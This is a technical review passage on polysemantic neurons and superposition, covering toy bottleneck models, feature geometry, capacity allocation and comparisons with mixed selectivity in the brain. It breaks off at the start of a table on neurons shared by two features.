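# Polysemantic neurons in small controlled networks and in large pre-trained models

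## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation. A neuron is monosemantic if it is active for one recognisable kind of input, such as curved edges at a particular angle, and polysemantic if it is active for several kinds that have nothing obvious in common. Polysemantic neurons matter most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. Researchers have produced polysemantic neurons in several ways in small networks whose inputs they designed, but it is much less settled why these neurons appear in large networks trained on photographs or text.

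The best-known example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents it as one of the "strange mixtures of ideas" found among neurons. The paper's method starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step so that the chosen neuron fires more strongly. A single picture tends to show only one of the things that excite a neuron, so the researchers generated several at once and penalized similarity between them. The pictures for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars, whereas those for a neuron in a later layer showed various kinds of balls, which are plainly related.

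*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the neuron responds to both cats and cars, rather than to a visual property they share, such as a rounded outline. The pictures optimised to activate it contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, and everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows another InceptionV1 neuron that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

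Such neurons make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. The connection between two neurons is a weight, a single number (in an image model, a small grid of numbers). A positive weight from a curve neuron to a circle neuron is easy to interpret as meaning that curves count as evidence for circles. A positive weight from unit 55 can't be interpreted this way. It may be useful only for cats or only for cars, and its effect for the other may be a side effect that another weight cancels. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider individually.

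### What counts as a feature

Researchers call the things that unit 55 mixes up "features", but they have never agreed on a definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for most later work with small networks, considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This seems too broad, because it includes "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures, as well as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a network has discovered before us, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might rely on. The third, which the paper loosely adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, cat faces can be a feature even though InceptionV1 mixes them with cars, provided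 that a big enough network would keep the two apart. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular and advises against committing to any definition too early. The definition is also hard to apply, because the larger network is usually hypothetical.

Researchers still use "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that the things called features include neurons, directions and components of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) deliberately defines a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in a model's activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out a simpler confusion, which is that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model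 and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Distinguishing features from neurons helps when comparing small networks with large ones. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, while a neuron is a part of the network. In a controlled model, or toy model, the experimenter chooses the features by choosing the input variables, so the true features, meaning those that generate the network's activations, are known. In a network pre-trained on photographs or text, researchers have to infer them.

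The part of the network that carries a feature is, on the usual assumption, a direction. Take a layer with m neurons. Its activations form a list of m numbers, a vector h. Each of n features has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction wᵢ in the m-dimensional space of activations, so that

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

or h = Wf for short, where wᵢ is column i of the matrix W. The route from the photograph to the value fᵢ may be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

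Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for a coordinate of such a layer that the architecture makes special, usually by applying an activation function to each coordinate separately. The common ReLU function, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. No such function is applied to a word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word. One could rotate all the embeddings, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates, so there is little point in asking what any one coordinate means. A rotation can't be undone in this way after a ReLU, because the ReLU changes the rotated numbers differently. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

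### Superposition and interference

The most widely held explanation of polysemantic neurons came from another observation in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from wheels in the lower part of its input and car windows in the upper part. In the next layer, they found the car feature spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this polysemanticity "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others. They guessed that sharing lets the network use fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They named this arrangement superposition.

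Geometry makes the idea plausible. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. The price of using them is interference. To read feature i one can project the activations onto its direction:

wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ, and it is zero if all the directions are perpendicular.

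In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small example with three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees to each other. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the result is exact. If two features are active with value 1, both come out at ½. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

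Sparsity matters because it makes features coincide less often. A feature is sparse if the probability p that it is active is small. Two independent features with p = 0.01 are active together on about one in ten thousand inputs, and a network can still perform well if it gets those inputs wrong.

Elhage and colleagues speak of superposition whenever a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state the idea as two conditions on a set of features. The direction of every feature must overlap with that of at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover all their values to within a stated tolerance ε. They measure recovery by

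Rᵢ² = 1 − (mean squared error in reading fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ),

which must be at least 1 − ε. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average. The recovery condition matters because overlapping directions alone might only mean that the network has muddled its features beyond repair. The same work also shows that interference is sometimes useful: where words tend to occur together, the presence of "December" can help to reconstruct "Christmas".

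### The same symptom without superposition

Polysemanticity is easily confused with superposition, but superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, while polysemanticity concerns how those directions lie relative to the neurons. A case with two features and two neurons, also in the survey by Shi and colleagues, illustrates the difference.

Call the features "cat" and "car". First put each on its own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The cat direction becomes (1, 1)/√2 and the car direction (−1, 1)/√2, which gives the following activations:

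| Input | Neurons 1 and 2 before rotation | Neurons 1 and 2 after rotation | Cat and car values read back after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| Car only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features. A cat raises neuron 1 and a car lowers it, while either one raises neuron 2. Anyone who examined the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the layer is not in superposition, because the inner product of the two feature directions is still zero. The features therefore don't interfere, and projecting onto the directions returns both values exactly, even when a cat and a car appear together.

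The table leaves out the activation function. A ReLU applied directly to the rotated pair would turn −0.71 into zero, and a car alone would then be decoded as half a cat and half a car. The network can avoid this by adding 1 to both neurons before the ReLU, which makes every number in the table positive, and subtracting it afterwards. The unrotated layer doesn't need this correction, which helps explain why an activation function favours features that align with individual neurons.

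The example also shows that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the list of features. After rotation, neuron 1 computes "cat minus car" and neuron 2 computes "cat plus car", up to a scale factor. Someone who took these to be the features would call the rotated layer monosemantic and the original layer polysemantic. The usual classification assumes that cat and car are the real features and the other two are mixtures, which is hard to justify from the definitions of a feature.

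If the features are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, some rotation of the layer will give each feature its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this point and suggests two reasons why training might leave perpendicular features off the axes. First, training often stops at a good solution rather than the best one. Second, when features are sparse, mixing them causes errors only on the rare inputs that contain both, so separating them would reduce the training loss only slightly. However, the post gives no demonstrated case from a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

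### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have long recorded from neurons that respond to more than one thing. They call this mixed selectivity, which the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables. These are typically task variables, such as which object a monkey has just seen and what it has to do next. In a footnote, Black and colleagues treat the term as the neuroscientific name for polysemanticity. The two overlap, but the benefit neuroscientists claim for mixed selectivity has little to do with fitting many features into few neurons.

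That benefit concerns the dimension of the population's activity. Take two yes-or-no variables, a and b, with one neuron for each. Their four combinations give four patterns of activity, which form the corners of a square. A third neuron that responds to a + b adds no dimension, because its activity follows from the other two and the four patterns still lie in a plane. A third neuron that responds to the product ab fires only when both variables hold, which lifts one corner out of the plane and makes the activity three-dimensional. A downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum can then detect when exactly one of the variables holds, by computing a + b − 2ab, which no weighted sum of a and b alone can do. *Neural population coding* explains more generally that non-linear mixing raises the dimension and so makes a linear readout more powerful, while linear mixing does not.

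Recordings from the prefrontal cortex fit this account. According to Shi and colleagues, the estimated dimension reached its maximum once the researchers had enlarged the recorded population by resampling, but it stayed below the maximum in a simulated population with the same noise whose neurons each responded to a single variable. A later paper, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, adds that mixed codes make the representation itself more reliable, regardless of the readout.

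This evidence that mixing helps a brain does little to explain why an image classifier would put cats and cars on one neuron. The rotated pair mixes its features linearly, so it gains no dimension, and the equation h = Wf is also linear in the features. Task variables also have some value on every trial, whereas the features in most toy models are usually absent. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work in which one form of mixing made individual stimuli harder to recover than halving the neurons' gain did. A population may therefore be excellent for classifying combinations of stimuli but poor for recovering each one.

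### Two open questions

Studies of small networks have produced two explanations for polysemantic neurons. In some of these networks, there are too few dimensions for each feature to have its own, so features share them. This is the capacity explanation. In others, there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but polysemantic neurons form anyway through accidents of initialization and training, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. It is unclear whether these causes also operate in large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy models that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model.

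Suppose that two neurons in a large image model both respond to cats and to cars. They might be a rotated pair, which represents the two features without loss or overlap, or they might belong to a crowded layer in which thousands of features share every neuron. Their responses to cats and cars could look much the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the directions of all the features that the layer represents, and nobody has a complete list of these for a pre-trained network.

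## Sharing dimensions when there are more features than room

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough that one can read every feature's direction from its weights. They used it to study how training allocates dimensions when there are too few for all the features.

### The bottleneck model

The network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to restore the original list. Each value xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The features are independent of each other. One can think of x as the activations of a much larger, imaginary network in which every feature has its own neuron. The computation has two steps:

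h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first step is the sum of feature directions from the previous section, with x in place of f. The second projects h onto each direction wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies a ReLU. Because both steps use the same matrix, each feature's direction is unambiguous. If the network doesn't represent a feature, a positive bias lets it always output the feature's average value. A negative bias can remove small amounts of interference from a feature the network does represent.

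Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the experimenter sets the importance Iᵢ of each feature. Importance stands in for how much a feature would help with a real task. A detector for floppy ears, for instance, is worth a lot to an ImageNet classifier, which has to tell many breeds of dog apart.

In one of the first experiments, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the trained network represented the five most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. When they were sparser, it represented more than five by overlapping their directions. The less important features began to overlap first, and at high sparsity all of them did. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. But when the researchers removed the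 ReLU from the smaller network, it represented only the five most important features, however sparse the data.

The linear network's loss explains this. Up to a constant factor, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum rewards the network for representing features, and the second penalizes every overlap, positive or negative. If all features are equally important, the two sums add up to the squared distance between the matrix WᵀW and the identity matrix. Because WᵀW has rank at most m, the squared distance can't fall below n − m. Storing m features perpendicularly and dropping the rest achieves this minimum, so overlapping directions can at best match it. If importance is unequal, the best solution is to store only the m most important features, perpendicularly. Sparsity only rescales the whole expression, so it doesn't change the best solution.

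With the ReLU, consider an input that contains a single active feature, with value 1. Averaged over such inputs, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove the error from small positive overlaps. The remaining error from sharing comes mainly from inputs on which several features are active at once, and these become rare as p falls.

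### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, with two on-off features and a single dimension to hold them. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One option is to store the features as opposites, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. The other option is to store the first feature exactly and always output zero for the second.

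| Features present | Probability | Output if stored as opposites | Squared error | Output if the second is dropped | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Storing the features as opposites fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the decoder misses both. The expected loss is therefore 2p². Dropping the second feature gives a loss of 1 whenever that feature is present, so the expected loss is p. With p = 0.05, sharing has an expected loss of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from dropping the feature. Sharing has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 1/2.

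The nonlinear decoder is essential here. At p = 0.05, the ReLU recovers each feature with an R² of about 0.95. The best linear readout from the same number h has an R² of exactly 1/2 at every p, because its estimate of the first feature also changes with the second.

The comparison so far is a little unfair to the second option, because zero is not the best constant guess for a dropped feature. Guessing the mean, p, reduces the expected squared error from p to the variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 in the example. Sharing is then better only when 2p² < p(1 − p), that is, when p < 1/3.

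The opposites can also have a bias. The weights shrink to ±√(1 − b), and both outputs gain a bias b between 0 and 1/2. The decoder is still exact when one feature is present, and it outputs b for both features when h = 0. The best b is the probability that both features are present given that h = 0, and this choice returns the crossover to 1/2. The exact crossover therefore depends on which parameters each option can adjust. This matters little for rare features, because the error of the opposites shrinks like p² while that of the other option shrinks like p.

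The same argument works in larger networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, start with m features in perpendicular directions and add one more as the opposite of an existing feature. This gains an amount of order p and loses one of order p², so an arrangement without sharing is never optimal when features are independent and rare enough.

### Dropped, shared or dedicated

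The bottleneck model may drop a feature, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a dimension of its own. The outcome depends on importance as well as sparsity.

The on-off example shows roughly when two features should share a dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and go back to guessing zero for a dropped feature. The loss is (1 + I)p² if the features share, Ip if the second is dropped, and p if the first is dropped. Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when p is below min(1, I)/(1 + I). Equally important features should share whenever p is below 1/2. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only when p is below 1/11, and otherwise the more important feature should have the dimension to itself.

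Elhage and colleagues drew this map for their own model, in which active features take values between 0 and 1. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions. When features are dense, the second feature goes straight from being dropped to having a dedicated dimension as its importance rises. When features are sparse, they share a dimension in a region between these two, which widens as p falls. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar diagram.

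The researchers also calculated the loss of three fixed solutions: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store them as opposites. The best of the three changes abruptly at the boundaries, so they describe the boundaries as phase changes, which is too simple in places. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias. He found that in part of the diagram the best weights move smoothly from one solution towards another, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth outcome, in which the network mixes the two features up rather than storing them as opposites. This can happen when both features are important and not very sparse, and the best weights are then nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each.

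The diagram also depends on which solution training reaches. McGrath's loss sometimes has two separate minima, and training may stop at the worse one. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the diagram shows the solutions that training reached and does not compare the best shared arrangement with the best unshared one.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many equally important features, the shared directions form recognisable shapes. To describe them one needs a measure of how much room a feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

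Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of feature dimensionality. It is 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all others, and smaller if others overlap with it. A dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than m.

For a pair of opposites of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has capacity 1/2. In a triangle, each direction has an overlap of −1/2 with the other two, which gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Elhage and colleagues found these and several other shapes in trained networks:

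| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

Their main experiment used 400 features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per represented feature fell, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the network stored nearly all of them in opposite pairs. Pairs may be favourable because, in m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, and opposite pairs reach this limit. Any denser arrangement has some positive interference, which the ReLU can't remove without the bias.

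In the pentagon, that help can make the network underestimate weaker features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, so when one feature is on, its two neighbours also receive a positive signal. Suppose the network lengthens the directions until |wᵢ|² is 1.45 and sets every bias to −0.45. It then outputs 1 for a lone feature with value 1 and zero for its neighbours, but it outputs only about 0.28 for a lone feature with value 0.5. The trained pentagons are a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and directions somewhat longer than 1.

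Larger networks combine these shapes by placing them in mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle then has capacity 2/3, and each in the pair has capacity 1/2. Features in the triangle never interfere with those in the pair. This limits how many features can interfere with any one feature, which may be why training tends to produce this arrangement.

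The regular shapes form only when the features are alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together change the geometry in other ways. The researchers call the structure in some ways "too elegant to be true" and think there is a good chance it is partly a quirk of their model.

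### How a limited capacity is divided

Scherlis and colleagues assume that total capacity can't exceed m, that each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. At the best allocation, all features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal loss reduction, which is the amount the loss would fall per unit of added capacity. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving a little capacity from a feature with a smaller marginal reduction to one with a larger one. The marginal reduction may be higher for a dedicated feature, whose capacity is already 1 and can't increase, and lower for a dropped feature, whose capacity is already 0 and can't decrease.

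Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature receives more of it. If the marginal value falls, it makes sense to spread capacity across features. If it rises, it is better to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

To calculate an allocation, Scherlis and colleagues use a different toy model. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and its output is the total of these squares plus a bias. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is

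(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where k is the average of xᵢ⁴. With the variance fixed at 1, k is the kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. The first sum is the error in representing the features themselves. The second comes from the products xᵢxⱼ that appear when a neuron squares a mixture of features, and these products vanish unless both features are active. A high kurtosis thus makes representing features more valuable relative to the cost of interference.

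The best allocation is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. This formula holds for k above 3. Features with vᵢ above λ receive a whole dimension, those with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) receive nothing, and those in between share.

For example, a model might have two neurons and four features with importance 8, 3, 2 and 0.5. Each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, and its value when active is uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero. These inputs have kurtosis k = 9/(5p) = 9, so the formula becomes Cᵢ = (4/3)vᵢ/λ − 1/3. If the first feature gets its own dimension and the last gets nothing, the middle two share the remaining dimension. Their capacities must then add up to 1, which gives λ = 4 and capacities of 2/3 and 1/3. This allocation is consistent because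 8 is above λ and 0.5 is below 2λ/(k − 1) = 1.

The marginal values confirm it. They are 128 for the first feature, 32 for each of the two that share, and 8 for the one that is left out. Any transfer of capacity from one of the first three features to the last would increase the loss. Repeating the calculation for rarer and for more common features gives the following capacities:

| Importance | p = 0.05 (k = 36) | p = 0.2 (k = 9) | p = 0.75 (k = 2.4) |
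|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, k is below 3, and the optimum gives each of the two most important features a whole dimension. The threshold is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, because both sums in the loss have the same weight at k = 3. The loss is then twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix that contains the importances. This is the same kind of problem as in the linear bottleneck, where overlap brings no benefit.

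Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis but does not determine it alone. A feature that equals zero half the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability has a kurtosis of 2, so it would never share in this model. If its active values were spread evenly over a range centred on zero, the kurtosis would be 3.6 and it could share. Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold is specific to this objective and to inputs centred on zero. The inputs of the ReLU bottleneck are never negative, so the threshold of 3 does not directly apply to them.

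### Where the two models agree

The bottleneck model must reproduce every feature separately, while the network with squared neurons must calculate one number from all of them. The two models also use different activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues compared their phase diagrams using squares, ReLUs and GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the main conclusions held for both. Very important features get their own dimension, and very unimportant ones are dropped. As importance falls, dense features go directly from having their own dimension to being dropped, whereas sparse features can share dimensions in between.

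In the model with squared neurons, a feature's capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it becomes more important. In the bottleneck model, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large region because features form opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the bottleneck model can share dimensions even if it is orders of magnitude more important than the others, which doesn't happen with squared neurons. How much sharing to expect therefore depends on the architecture, even with identical data.

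Scherlis and colleagues also proved that if an arrangement uses all the available capacity, its features divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the features' directions are spread so that no direction of the subspace is favoured over another. The pairs, triangles and pentagons are small groups of this kind. The model with squared neurons instead puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group.

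In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 bottlenecks to check whether they use all their capacity. Each had 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, with sparsity levels ranging from always active to active 1% of the time. The capacities added up to almost exactly m throughout. The researchers also gave a different proof of the earlier result that full use of capacity forces features into perpendicular, evenly spread groups. This result covers all the shapes in the table above, but it doesn't predict which shape will form. At high sparsity, the networks left a little capacity unused, and a few features spread across several groups. The geometry is therefore least reliable for very sparse features, which benefit most from sharing dimensions.

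### The same bottleneck at a larger scale

Most early experiments used no more than a few hundred features. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU bottleneck with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average (p = 0.005). The active values ranged from 0 to 2.

Narrow networks represented some features with directions of similar, substantial length and dropped the others, whose directions had almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. As the researchers increased m, the networks represented more features until they included every one. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so they shared dimensions among some features while dropping others.

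A simple comparison explains the split. A dropped feature causes a fixed error, roughly proportional to p. A represented feature suffers from interference, which grows with the number E of features active at once and shrinks as the network gets wider. Representing everything becomes worthwhile at a width of about

m* ≈ E log(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 the expression comes to about 265. Well below this width, the loss is roughly proportional to E and depends little on m. Well above it, the loss grows approximately with E² and falls in proportion to 1/m. If some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first, and it needs a greater width before it represents them all.

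In the model with squared neurons, identical features each receive a capacity of m/n when k is above 3. In the ReLU bottleneck, a feature may be missing only because the layer is too narrow and other, equally useful features happened to be represented instead, which limits what one can infer from its absence. The result rests partly on an approximation that treats interference as random noise, but its predictions agree well with the trained networks.

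*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows that the benefit of sharing doesn't depend on the ReLU or the bias. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, removes the bias and uses inputs that are symmetric around zero. It then measures how far a network can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. With m dimensions and features that are each active with probability p, a linear network can achieve a reduction of order pm, as can a nonlinear one that keeps its features perpendicular. If features may overlap and are very sparse, with p below about 1/m^q, the best possible reduction is of order pm^q. With cubes and 10 dimensions, that is better by a factor of order 100, provided there are more than 1,000 features and each is active on fewer than about one input in 1,000. For less sparse features, the upper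 and lower bounds don't match, so the theorem doesn't determine how much sharing helps.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier problem for on-off features. The decoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b) must be positive for exactly the features that are present, but its values need not be correct. If the feature directions are evenly spread and nearly perpendicular, this works with high probability when the average number of active features is somewhat below m/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features is limited to only about √m of them.

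One example in the paper has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with any two directions overlapping by the same amount, either positively or negatively. The decoder is guaranteed to work for any three active features, and the paper also shows it working on an input with six. A network trained on average error can go beyond the guaranteed number, because failing on rare combinations adds little to its average error. The theorems apply to directions with suitable properties and don't prove that training finds them, but the directions and negative biases resemble those that others have found in trained bottlenecks.

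### Shared dimensions without special axes

These bottleneck results do not yet concern neurons, because the m numbers in h have no activation function. The ReLU acts only on the output, which has one unit for each feature by design. As with word embeddings, one can therefore rotate the hidden layer freely. Replacing W by QW, where Q is a rotation, leaves WᵀW and hence every output unchanged.

Four features can be stored as two opposite pairs in a plane. Each coordinate of h responds to two features if the pairs lie along the axes, and to all four if the pairs are rotated by 45 degrees. The training objective favours neither arrangement, so the bottleneck shows that features share dimensions, but not yet that neurons are polysemantic.

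The model of Scherlis and colleagues does have neurons, because it squares each hidden unit separately. But it adds up the squares, and the sum is the squared length of Wx, which a rotation also leaves unchanged. Some neurons must respond to several features if the network represents more than m of them, but the model doesn't determine which features they combine. The size of the groups limits the possible mixtures. If features share dimensions in many small groups, some rotation confines each neuron to a few features, but if they share them in one large group, every choice of axes leaves neurons that mix many features. Finding out which mixtures training produces requires a model that applies an activation function to the hidden layer and whose output depends on the choice of axes.

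## Shared neurons and shared computation

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU to the bottleneck model, this time on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Rotating h now changes the output, so the coordinates of h count as neurons. Each row of W lists how strongly one neuron responds to each feature, so the weights alone show whether the neuron is polysemantic.

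### Copying features through neurons

The researchers trained this model on the same kind of sparse data, with 10 features and 5 neurons. Each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Because such small networks were hard to optimize, the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. When features were dense, the model's neurons were monosemantic. As features became rarer, some neurons began to respond to a few features while others still responded to only one. As features became rarer still, the polysemantic neurons gradually responded to more of them.

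The best network kept the same pattern of weights over whole ranges of sparsity, so neurons seem to change in steps, much as features do in the phase diagram. The researchers were not sure how to formalise this. Typical training runs often ended in similar solutions, but the selected networks show the pattern more clearly.

Elhage and colleagues raise the serious objection that nothing in their own model's task requires the hidden ReLU. The network only has to copy its input, and the ReLU interferes with this. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the activations above zero and leaves the ReLU with no effect. Positive biases rescued the rotated pair of cat and car features in the same way. Without biases, a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them. The model therefore uses its hidden neurons as nonlinear units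 only when it cannot avoid doing so.

### Computing absolute values

Their next model needs the ReLU. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network has separate weights into and out of the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, training found the expected solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features if no neurons are shared. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute values of more features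 by sharing neurons among them.

At intermediate sparsity, many neurons were still pure while others in the same layer were highly polysemantic, even though they all had the same activation function and went through the same training. The pure neurons tended to handle the most important features.

Many of the mixed neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. If the weights are 1 and 0.2, the secondary feature alone can never raise the activation above 0.2, so the strongest activations will all involve the primary feature. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would call it monosemantic. Researchers have found similar neurons in language models, with a clear meaning at high activations and other meanings at lower ones. Elhage and colleagues point out this resemblance but regard it as only suggestive.

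They also traced how two features can share a neuron without ruining each other's output. Suppose that a neuron handles the positive side of feature A and the negative side of feature B. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, it can't distinguish A = 1 from B = −1. In the trained network, the researchers found unequal weights instead, such as 2 and −½ going in and ½ and 2 coming out. Another neuron detected A and inhibited the output for B. The table shows the effect of these weights, with an inhibiting weight of −4 added for illustration:

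| Input | Correct outputs for A and B | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
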